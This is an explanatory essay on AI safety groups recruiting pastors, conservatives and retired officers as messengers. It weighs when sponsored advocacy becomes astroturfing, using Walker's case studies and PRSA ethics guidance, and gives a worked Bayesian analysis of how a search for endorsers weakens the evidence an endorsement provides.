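# Recruiting unexpected messengers on AI risk, and the problem of authenticity

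## Why AI safety groups look for conservative, military and religious voices

AI safety groups are organisations, mostly nonprofits, that try to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence, above all the danger that people lose control of it. Their staff and money come largely from secular and technical circles. Some have begun to look for unexpected messengers, such as Trump supporters, pastors and retired military officers. An unexpected messenger is someone whose group, politics or profession would lead an audience to expect them to hold a different view on AI or to say nothing about it. Cultivation means deliberately finding, briefing, training, funding or promoting these people.

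Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, is the kind of messenger AI safety groups look for. *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal column by Higgins (2026), describes a sermon in which he warned that "AI wants to be God". He preached it because his congregation of about 150 people kept asking about AI. Hutchinson told Higgins that no other anxiety, including wars and the economy, had ranked so high in his roughly fifty years of preaching. By this account, no campaign prompted the sermon. A safety group that wanted the same sermon in five hundred churches could not wait for each congregation to ask. It would have to find the pastors, explain the subject to them and perhaps pay for their time, and a churchgoer who learned of this would have some reason to wonder whether the warning was the pastor's or the group's.

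### The groups and their donors

The gravest warning is that an AI system more capable than people could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Campaigners call this existential risk. Some want an immediate halt to work on such systems, while others mainly want the public to know that time may be short. In April 2026, most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims that humanity was in imminent danger, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, were themselves issuing loud warnings and calling for slower development.

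A few donors supply much of the money for AI safety work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By a rough count of its published grants, it gave about $400 million to AI safety work in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million that year. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, and industry-backed political committees accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour that company.

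For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elites in universities, think tanks, AI laboratories and government to take existential risk seriously. Efforts to reach the general public are more recent and rely on people who already have an audience. All the videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an outside creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Not every paid partner shares the groups' fear. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Post he leaned towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

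A survey of which warnings about AI Americans find compelling has pushed campaigners to rethink how they address the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that messages about jobs were the most compelling, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now campaign on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and reached only fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

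This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last even if people worry about the risk it describes. In surveys the paper cites, around 60% of respondents expressed concern about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. According to a Neuroscience News summary, people worried far more about immediate harms than existential ones, but headlines about catastrophe did raise their concern about it.

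The Seismic test also varied only the message, not the speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. A group that wants to keep talking about extinction could instead conclude that it needs different messengers, though the data do not establish this. The paper does rely on research going back to the 1940s, which found that the main influence on how people voted was in-person contact with opinion leaders in their community. A pastor or local party organiser fits that description much better than a Berkeley researcher does.

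### Effective altruism and its reputation on the right

Many of the AI safety movement's donors and staff have ties to effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI became prominent among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe. Many adherents went to work at AI companies, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

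People can fear AI without accepting effective altruism. Williams (2026), who wants AI stopped, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. The movement's opponents in Washington treat AI safety and effective altruism as the same thing. In September 2026, after company leaders called for a slower pace of AI development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the organisations involved the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

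The hostility has several causes. One is partisanship. Forlini notes that 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey placed themselves on the left, and that the group was mostly male, white, young and highly educated, which makes it easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. Another is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was the movement's best-known champion until he was convicted of fraud. There is also a more philosophical objection. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (The Free Press, 2026), Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, complains that a morality that counts everyone equally gives no special place to one's own country, children or even species, and compares its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

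The accusation most relevant to recruitment is that the movement conceals its involvement. Sankar calls it an "unseen force". *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research bodies and advocacy groups. A critic who already believes this will see a newly recruited pastor as another part of the network.

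Forlini sees much of the campaign against effective altruism as a tactic to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The campaign has not obviously worked on the general public. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. AI safety groups have a harder time with Republican officials and activists, who associate a warning with effective altruism if it comes from an organisation the movement funds. A conservative can give the same warning without that association, unless people learn that effective altruists funded the message.

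### Republican government and Republican voters

Republicans have held the White House and both houses of Congress since January 2025. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts how divisions among them helped defeat a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that summer. The ban was in a budget bill that had already passed the House, and Republicans had enough Senate seats to pass the bill without a single Democrat. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors objected that the ban would take away states' power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a new Texas law protecting children. Senator Josh Hawley and other Republicans rebelled, Steve Bannon and others pressed Senator Marsha Blackburn to abandon a compromise, and the Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to one. The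 episode showed people trying to regulate AI that Republican objections could stop a measure that Democrats could not block on their own.

In response, a group that included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political committees that would target AI-sceptical candidates. Industry backers have since paid for influencer campaigns as well. President Trump sided with those who want to speed up AI development. In September 2026 he told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax", referring to fears that AI would take over. His administration regularly argues that a slowdown would let China get ahead.

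Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and will replace the Republican majorities in January 2027. But Trump keeps the veto, so almost any AI law will still need his support or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Republican voters are more worried about AI than the government they elected. The longest-running measure is a Pew Research Center question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. In June 2025 the parties were level, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party. Before that, Republicans had been the more concerned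 party.

Questions about pace and severity divide the parties more. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a YouGov poll a few days earlier, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap is narrower on extinction. In another YouGov survey, which asked about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

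AI is only partly a nonpartisan issue. The parties agree on the remedy in general terms. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. But Republicans care more about competing with China. They are also the group most inclined to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, although that trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Republicans are a promising audience for campaigners because more than half are already uneasy and many are not yet convinced that the danger is grave.

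This audience also has other priorities. In a 2026 poll by The Argument, a quarter of voters thought that humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue, and only 6% of voters put AI among their top two. Politicians are not well placed to change that. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said that neither could do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

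### What an unexpected speaker adds

People who hear a warning wonder why the speaker is giving it. They expect an AI safety campaigner to warn about AI whether the case is strong or weak. A Trump supporter has no such ongoing reason to do so and may annoy friends by speaking, so listeners are more likely to conclude that something about the case was convincing. People also take cues from those they regard as part of their own group. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's War Room podcast, told Woolf that people look to politicians "for social proof". He said that critics of the technology companies, such as Blackburn and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, counter the signal that Trump sends by embracing those companies.

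Conservatives can reach Republican officials and voters, and their presence makes it harder to dismiss regulation as a project of the left. Clergy see their audience every week and can argue from beliefs about what a human being is, which takes no knowledge of computer science. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described the evangelical objection to Woolf as a belief that people are made in God's image and "are not to be superseded by anything else". Retired officers are useful against the China argument because it is hard to accuse a general of indifference to American power. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction resonated mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which hints at who might listen to retired officers. The result leaves open whether those groups would respond more strongly if an officer delivered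 the message.

Many such people speak up without prompting from the safety movement. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that the Catholic bishops of the United States have formed their own AI task force and are meeting technology leaders and lawmakers. This is organic convergence, in which groups with different values reach similar conclusions for their own reasons, but the conclusions often still differ. Paxton wants Texas to keep regulation light. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but also wanted AI "accelerating responsibly", which is close to the opposite of what ControlAI wants. AI companies are approaching religious leaders too, and *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (PBS News, 2026) reports that executives have been asking them for moral guidance. A safety group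 that wants a conservative or a pastor to deliver its own warning in time to affect a vote therefore often has to arrange it. Humans First, which recruits conservative organisers, and the grants now on offer to religious leaders are attempts to do that.

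## When support for a messenger becomes astroturfing

Companies recruited unexpected messengers long before AI safety groups did. Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, stood to lose customers if the American tax authority let people skip filing a return. *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) describes how consultants for the company and its allies recruited religious leaders and officials of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to argue that such a system could hurt disadvantaged people. Because policymakers often discount a company's own lobbying as self-interest, consultants look for people with no obvious stake, train them and sometimes create new organisations for them to speak through.

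An AI safety group that trains a pastor uses some of the same techniques. In interviews for *Grassroots for Hire*, his 2014 book about these consultants, Walker regularly heard the defence that if citizens really hold a view, it should not matter who helped them voice it. The defence has some force, but it covers only what the speaker believes, and audiences assume more than sincere belief when a pastor or a general seems to speak unprompted.

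### Sincerity, independence and representation

An audience that finds a messenger authentic accepts that the messenger believes the message (sincerity), would have spoken, and said the same things, without a sponsor (independence), and belongs to the group he or she seems to speak for (representation). Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

A man who left the ministry twenty years ago and is convinced that AI endangers humanity might take a salary from a safety group to read its statements as "Pastor Jim". He is sincere, but he is neither independent nor a pastor. A self-styled military expert who never served might think the danger is nonsense and write an alarming book because alarming books sell. He is independent of any sponsor, but he is neither sincere nor what he claims to be. The elected president of a veterans' association might accept a fee to read a statement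 that most members endorse and he privately doubts. He represents them well enough, though he is neither sincere nor independent.

Real cases are usually harder to classify. In 2010 the US Department of Education proposed to cut off federal student aid to colleges whose graduates could not comfortably repay their loans. Dawn Connor, who was training as a veterinary technician at a for-profit college in Wisconsin, helped lead a group called Students for Academic Choice against the rule. By Walker's account, she liked her college and felt strongly about the issue. But the colleges' trade association supplied the group's website and initial resources, and Connor acknowledged that the idea for the group came from representatives of the colleges. A reporter who asked her only whether she was sincere would not have learned of the industry's role.

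Representation is the hardest of the three to pin down, because a person can belong to a group without speaking for it. Membership lets a Baptist pastor explain his worries about AI in terms other Baptists share, but it does not show that they are worried too. Sponsors benefit when audiences confuse membership with representation, and they may choose speakers for how a coalition will look. When Walker surveyed consultants about their main campaigns, minority groups were the most common secondary target, which he reads as a sign of some tokenism.

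### What a sponsor can provide

Independence comes in degrees. The table lists common forms of support, roughly in order of how much influence they give the sponsor.

| Form of support | What the sponsor can influence |
|---|---|
| Invitation or briefing | Which subject the messenger thinks about, and whose evidence he or she hears |
| Introductions to journalists | How many people hear the message |
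| Media training | How the messenger puts it, and which points come first |
| Travel costs | Which events the messenger can attend |
| Project grant | What work the messenger does for a fixed period |
| Salary | The messenger's livelihood |
| Agreed talking points | The content of the message |
| Written script | The exact words |
| New organisation built around the speaker | The platform, its name, and who appears to stand behind the message |

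The order is only rough because it combines money with control over words, and the two don't always go together. A salaried adviser may have a contract that lets her contradict her employer in public, while an unpaid volunteer may read from a script. The amount of money also matters. Travel costs mean little to a retired general with a good pension, but a pastor whose small church gets half its budget from a grant may keep quiet about a disagreement, without being asked, because he hopes to renew it.

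A briefing gives the sponsor no leverage over the messenger, but it may change the messenger's beliefs more than a salary would. A general who has never thought about AI and leaves a two-day briefing alarmed is sincere. But the sponsor picked the lecturers and the evidence, and the general may not know what other lecturers would have told him. Support can also accumulate, with an invitation leading to media training, then a grant, then a job, and no single step obviously makes the messenger the group's spokesperson.

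### From convergence to front groups

Bruce Yandle, an expert on regulation, gave the standard example of organic convergence. Baptists want bars and liquor stores closed on Sundays for religious reasons, and bootleggers want the same because it brings them customers. Neither group arranges the other's support. *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (Walker, 2012) calls such tacit coalitions "rare and fortuitous" and says businesses often have to "manufacture their own Baptists".

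Groups in an open coalition coordinate their work and may share money, but they publicly name their members and funders. Sponsored advocacy is any advocacy that someone other than the speaker pays for or organises, openly or not. A front group is an organisation that a sponsor sets up or uses to hide who is behind a campaign. Astroturfing is advocacy that a hidden sponsor organises or pays for and presents as spontaneous support from ordinary people or an independent group. It does not require a front group, since a sponsor can forge letters or hire a crowd. Walker describes an online advertisement that offered people $20 an hour to attend a rally on behalf of a television network and told them not to talk to the press.

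The word "astroturfing" comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In 1985 Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas dismissed a pile of letters he had received by saying that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf". The subject of the letters is uncertain. Walker attributes them to the insurance industry. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, say that they came from opponents of a tax increase on alcohol, and leave open whether the story is accurate.

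Scholars still disagree about what counts as astroturfing. Walker finds that critics use the term on three grounds: someone paid or pressured the participants, the participants did not believe or understand what they were saying, or a wealthy sponsor was hiding behind them. He gives the first little weight because almost every advocacy group offers its supporters some incentive, even if only information and company. Most definitions depend on the hidden sponsor, including the one Walker gave in UCLA's *Dr. Edward Walker Talks “Astroturfing” and the Rise of Misinformation Campaigns* (2021), where he described an effort to mobilise the public in a way that "distances that mobilization" from its sponsor.

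In a 2015 article about Uber, however, Walker defined astroturfing more broadly, as participation that looks grassroots but is orchestrated for a rich patron. Uber had put a petition in its app against New York's proposed cap on its vehicles, and the mayor and city council eventually received 17,000 emails opposing the cap. Uber's sponsorship was obvious. A definition that covers its petition might also cover a church campaign whose pastors announce from the pulpit that an AI safety group is paying for it. It seems better to reserve "astroturfing" for deception and call the open kind "sponsored advocacy", which people can still dislike for other reasons.

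Alloing and colleagues reviewed the research on astroturfing, found no stable definition, and proposed sorting cases by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the participants are who they appear to be. Bell, a Canadian telecommunications company, met neither criterion in 2014 when it encouraged employees to post favourable reviews of its apps without revealing its role. Friends of Glass presents itself as a movement of European citizens and attracts real supporters, but a public relations agency runs it for the makers of glass bottles. Amazon's interest was plain when tweets against unionisation appeared, supposedly from its employees.

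A campaign of pastors or veterans with a hidden funder would most resemble Friends of Glass, because the people would be real. Alloing and colleagues' scheme is less helpful about pay. It counts paid people as an inauthentic public, along with fake accounts, so a salaried military adviser who believes what he says would be in the same class as a bot. His salary is a reason to doubt his independence, but it doesn't change the fact that he is a retired officer.

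*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) quotes at length a 2006 work by the public relations scholars Fitzpatrick and Palenchar, who distinguish coalitions from front groups by their openness. Both spend money, mobilise people and work behind the scenes, and both nonprofits and companies use them. But coalitions act "in the light of day" and reveal their backers, while front groups exist to mislead the public and policymakers. On this view, an AI safety charity that hides its role is in the same position as a tobacco company that does so, even if its cause is good.

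Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) write in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* that ethical sponsors seek endorsements from existing groups that people already know and trust, whereas front groups are usually created by their sponsors. Whether a group already existed is therefore a useful clue but not proof either way, because a new veterans' group can disclose its funders from its first day and a sponsor can hide behind a century-old church.

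Members of the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) pledge to follow a code of ethics that requires them to "reveal the sponsors for causes and interests represented". The code's examples of improper conduct include running "grass roots" or letter-writing campaigns to legislators for undisclosed interest groups. PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2008) recommends the term "front group" over "astroturfing" because Astroturf is a registered trademark. PRSA's *Ethics Case Study Front Group* (2011) also covers misleading descriptions of a campaign's goals, tactics or participants, so naming the sponsor is not always enough.

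The code binds only PRSA's members, so it may not cover a safety group that does its own outreach. The law doesn't fill this gap either. When Walker wrote his book, federal rules required lobbyists to register if they contacted officials directly, but not if they mobilized the public to do so, and advocacy groups did not have to name their donors. A campaign could follow these rules and still be astroturfing.

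### Why some sponsored campaigns fail

Walker's main evidence about what makes sponsored campaigns succeed comes from comparing two companies. In 2005 trade unions were attacking Wal-Mart over pay and health insurance. That December a group called Working Families for Wal-Mart appeared, with a steering committee of 16 community leaders. Its main spokesman at first was Ira Combs, a bishop who led a Michigan church and said nobody was paying him. Half of the committee had direct or indirect financial ties to Wal-Mart. The company described itself as the group's largest backer but turned out to be the only one. The public relations firm Edelman ran the campaign and did not initially disclose its role. In 2006 reporters revealed that a cheerful blog by a couple driving from one Wal-Mart car park to the next was also part of the campaign. Wal-Mart folded the group into its public relations department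 the following year.

Canadian National, a railway company, wanted to buy a line around Chicago to move freight trains out of the city centre. It expected more trains in 34 towns and fewer in 80 other places. Suburban residents objected, and more than 5,100 attended a single hearing. The company's consultants then telephoned likely voters along its existing tracks, told them who the client was, explained the proposal and asked what they thought. If residents were willing, the consultants turned their own words into letters and sent the letters to them to sign. The campaign produced more than 800 communications to the federal regulator, including over 600 letters. The regulator approved the purchase on 24 December 2008, citing the relief for neighbourhoods that already had heavy traffic.

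Walker concludes that sponsored campaigns work when they are open about the client and find people who care about the issue for their own reasons, and that astroturfing is often ineffective as well as unethical. His comparison of the Wal-Mart and Canadian National campaigns supports this less firmly than he suggests. Working Families for Wal-Mart also suffered from a leader's racially insensitive remarks and a website devoted to personal attacks on critics. Canadian National had the support of Chicago's mayor and other railways. Part of Walker's account of its campaign also comes from the consultants who ran it.

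His own opening example is evidence against this. The student campaign against the loan rule played down the industry's role, and the government then weakened the rule so that it would affect about 5% of for-profit colleges instead of 16%. Other industry-backed groups were also lobbying, so the students may not deserve the credit, but hiding the sponsor did not ruin the effort. Scholars can also study only the hidden campaigns that somebody has exposed, so their sample is biased. In an experiment, Pfau and colleagues found that such campaigns persuaded people until they learned of the deception. A safety group tempted to hide its funding therefore cannot assume that concealment will fail, and will need another reason to refrain.

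### Four tests

Four tests help to assess a particular messenger. Only disclosure bears directly on whether the advocacy is astroturfing. The other three show how much of the messenger's apparent independence and support is real.

One test for astroturfing is whether the person would have said the same thing without the sponsor. Earlier sermons, articles or votes are the best evidence. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached about AI because his congregation kept asking, passes easily. Most cases are harder to judge because nobody can observe what the messenger would have done unprompted. People can also fail the test and still have their own reasons for supporting the message. By the consultants' account, few of the Chicago residents knew about the regulator's review before getting the call, so most would not have written, but they had their own reasons to want fewer trains.

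Whether support becomes astroturfing depends on who can change or veto the final text. The Chicago letters show that a sponsor can type a letter without supplying the opinion in it. One useful sign of the messenger's independence is whether he or she ever says anything the sponsor dislikes. If a pastor takes a safety group's money and still tells his congregation that he opposes a halt to AI development, that is better evidence of his independence than any clause in a grant agreement.

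**Is the tie disclosed?** A sponsor can disclose too little, too late or to the wrong people. A pastor who mentions a grant on his website but not in the sermon has told journalists but not his congregation. Wal-Mart named itself as a backer but misled people about how much of the money it provided. Naming an intermediary but not the donor behind it has a similar effect. For AI safety groups, this is the most likely failing, given that critics already call effective altruism an "unseen force". PRSA's *Ethical Standards Advisory Disclosure* adds that people need the information before they have to use it. Releasing it at midnight on a Friday, or on an obscure blog, destroys trust.

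**Is there a real constituency?** An organisation that claims to speak for veterans or churchgoers should have members from that group who know what they have joined. Its claim is stronger if those members can remove the leader and would carry on in some form without the sponsor's money. The test depends on whom the speaker claims to represent, so an individual who claims to speak only for himself does not need a constituency.

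### Hard cases

PRSA's *Ethics Case Study Front Groups Discussion Guide* describes an imaginary citizens' group for affordable public transport that a public relations firm has agreed to organise and manage. Members have to decide whether the firm may omit the sponsor's name. That question is easy to answer under the code, but the invented cases below are harder.

Suppose a pastor preaches twice about AI in the spring because he is worried about lonely teenagers and chatbots. In the autumn, a safety group gives him $40,000 to run workshops for other clergy, which he could not have afforded himself. If he announces the grant at each workshop and writes his own material, this is open sponsored advocacy. But if by winter he is preaching about human extinction, the group can't defend him by pointing out that he spoke about AI before it met him, because his earlier sermons were not about extinction.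 The test of whether he would have said it without the group's support has to apply to the particular message.

A retired general writes an unpaid op-ed demanding human control over autonomous weapons. Three months later a safety group hires her as an adviser, and she publishes a second op-ed that makes the same argument and describes her only as a retired general. She would very probably have made that argument without the job, and the words may be entirely hers. The second op-ed is still astroturfing if the group commissioned or placed it, but that word is too strong if she wrote it in her own time and the group had no part in it. In either case she should have disclosed the job, because readers will take her for an outsider.

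Even the unpaid article may be influenced by the prospect of a job. Once a group is known for hiring generals who write alarming op-eds, an officer looking for work has a reason to write one, even if the group has never contacted her. She may not have admitted this motive to herself, and none of the four tests detects it well.

A mother of three founded and runs a county group against unsafe AI. She writes every leaflet, and the group has 200 active members. One wealthy donor provides nearly all of its budget through a foundation with a neutral name, and has asked the foundation not to tell her. She believes that small donations keep the group going. She passes every test except disclosure, which she fails because she doesn't know about the donor. The donor is still astroturfing if the foundation lets officials and reporters take the group for a self-supporting local movement. The consultants'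 defence is weakest here, since her sincerity is not in doubt and the donor has still deceived her along with everyone else.

Suppose five hundred pastors accept no money but preach about AI on the same Sunday from an outline that a safety group wrote, and each tells his congregation where the outline came from. Most of the pastors would not otherwise have raised the subject, but they have not misled anyone in the pews. If the group then tells senators that five hundred churches have spontaneously risen up about AI, that claim is astroturfing, even though every pastor was honest. A sponsor can mislead one audience with endorsements whose origins were fully disclosed to another.

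Finally, suppose a safety group pays for a "National Veterans' Council on AI", states on every page that it is the only funder, and recruits twelve retired officers who say what they like. This is not astroturfing as defined above, because the sponsor isn't hidden. But the name suggests a group of thousands, so it may still break PRSA's guidance against misleading descriptions of participants, and Walker's broader definition from the Uber article might well include it. The simplest remedy is a name that doesn't exaggerate the group's size.

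## How recruitment changes what an endorsement proves

A pastor who believes what he says, takes no money and tells everyone which group contacted him has deceived nobody. His endorsement may still be poor evidence that a warning about AI is true, because of how the group found him. The worked example shows why, using illustrative probabilities that nobody has measured for real pastors or generals.

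### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an AI safety group warns that AI systems will escape human control unless governments act. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the warning is true. She then learns that it has been endorsed by a conservative pastor she has followed for years and knows to be sceptical of such warnings. How much his endorsement should change her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would endorse the warning if it were true, divided by the probability that he would endorse it if it were false.

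Say he would endorse a true warning with probability 0.20 and a false one with probability 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 10. To apply it, the listener turns her 20% into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability:

- Odds before: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after: 0.25 × 10 = 2.5
- Probability after: 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 71%

A campaigner employed by the safety group might endorse the warning with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so the endorsement would raise the listener's estimate that the warning is true only from 20% to about 22%.

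Several formal models rest on this asymmetry. Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes prefer biased advice, even when it is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way a neutral adviser's cannot. But such advisers rarely surprise anyone, so if the sceptical pastor says nothing, the listener's belief should fall only from 20% to about 17%.

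Newspaper endorsements offer some evidence that real audiences reason this way. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, modelled a newspaper that endorses the Democratic candidate for president if its information about the candidates passes a threshold, with a higher threshold for right-leaning papers. By their formula, an endorsement that a paper had a 35% chance of making carries more than five times the weight of one it had a 90% chance of making. An earlier version, Knight and Chiang (2008), tested the model on surveys of 32,014 people during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns. According to Brown University (2011), where Knight worked, the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 won over less than 1% of its readers. The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore, which the model had given a probability of only 35%, won over about 3% of its readers.

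The model assumes that voters know which way each newspaper leans. Someone who hears a recruited pastor may know how sceptical pastors usually are, but may not know that a group went looking for one who would agree with it.

### A search through a hundred sceptics

Now suppose the safety group approaches 100 sceptics, each with the same probabilities as the pastor, and puts forward someone who sincerely agrees. The listener learns only that a sceptic has endorsed the warning. What matters is now the probability that the search finds at least one willing speaker:

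- If the warning is true: 1 − 0.80^100 ≈ 1.00
- If the warning is false: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87
- Likelihood ratio: 1.00 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15
- Odds after: 0.25 × 1.15 ≈ 0.29, a probability of about 22%

The group can expect two of its hundred sceptics to accept the warning even if it is false, and it needs only one. Listeners should give that speaker's endorsement about as much weight as one from the group's own campaigner, even though the speaker is sincere, nobody lied and nobody took money.

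The evidence weakens steadily as the search grows:

| Sceptics approached | Chance of finding a speaker if the warning is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 4.9 | 55% |
| 25 | 0.996 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 22% |

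Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses. A lawyer can hire one expert after another and call only the one whose report helps the client. In *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, Gelbach (2014) compares this to repeating a soil test that wrongly finds contamination in clean soil 5% of the time. After 15 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 50%, and after 100 it is over 99%. In his model, when the stakes are high enough, each side keeps hiring until it gets a helpful result, and the experts who testify have "zero informational content".

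### What suspicion does

Listeners rarely know whether a group has run a search. Suppose that before anyone speaks, the listener gives a 5% chance that a group is searching through 100 sceptics, and a 95% chance that any endorsement she hears will come from the independent pastor. She has to average over the two possibilities:

- Probability of an endorsement if the warning is true: 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.240
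- Probability if it is false: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.87 ≈ 0.062
- Likelihood ratio: about 3.8, which takes her to about 49%

If she starts with a 30% chance of a search, the ratio is about 1.6 and her belief only reaches 29%.

A small suspicion weakens the endorsement this much because a search nearly always produces a speaker, while an independent sceptic seldom speaks. The listener who put the chance of a search at 5% before hearing the endorsement should put it at about 46% afterwards. The effect is much smaller if 5% is her estimate, after hearing this particular speaker, that he came from a search. She should then believe the warning with a probability of about 69%, or 57% if that estimate is 30%.

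General suspicion of recruitment therefore makes speakers who were never recruited less persuasive. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor, would persuade fewer strangers if they expected AI safety groups to be behind sermons like his.

An endorsement can even count against the warning. The calculation so far assumes that groups search equally often whether or not their warnings are true. Richard Posner, an American judge whose proposal Gelbach discusses, wanted lawyers to name every expert they had approached, so jurors could infer that a party on its twentieth expert had a weak case. A listener might likewise think a search is more likely when the warning is false. If she puts the probability of a search at 5% for a true warning and 30% for a false one, the endorsement's likelihood ratio is about 0.88, and hearing it should lower her belief in the warning from 20% to 18%.

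In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) study a similar reversal, in which some voters like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. Other researchers have sometimes attributed this to motivated reasoning, but Cohen and colleagues describe circumstances in which a rational voter would react the same way.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

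The hundred sceptics probably don't make up their minds independently. They may be friends, or listen to the same podcasts. If they fall into ten circles of ten, and everyone in a circle always gives the same answer, asking all hundred amounts to asking ten people, and the ratio is 4.9 instead of 1.15. If all hundred always agree, the ratio goes back to 10. So the calculation may understate how much a single recruited speaker's endorsement proves. But the same connections weaken the evidence from several speakers, since ten pastors from one circle provide no more evidence than one.

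The result also depends heavily on how often people endorse false warnings. If the sceptics would endorse one only once in a thousand times, finding a speaker by searching through a hundred of them would still give a ratio of about 10.5. A search does little harm when the people approached are very hard to fool, which is a reason to prefer messengers who know the subject. A one-sided briefing can weaken an endorsement even if the group approached nobody else. If it raised the pastor's probabilities of endorsing to 0.50 for a true warning and 0.25 for a false one, the ratio would be only 2.

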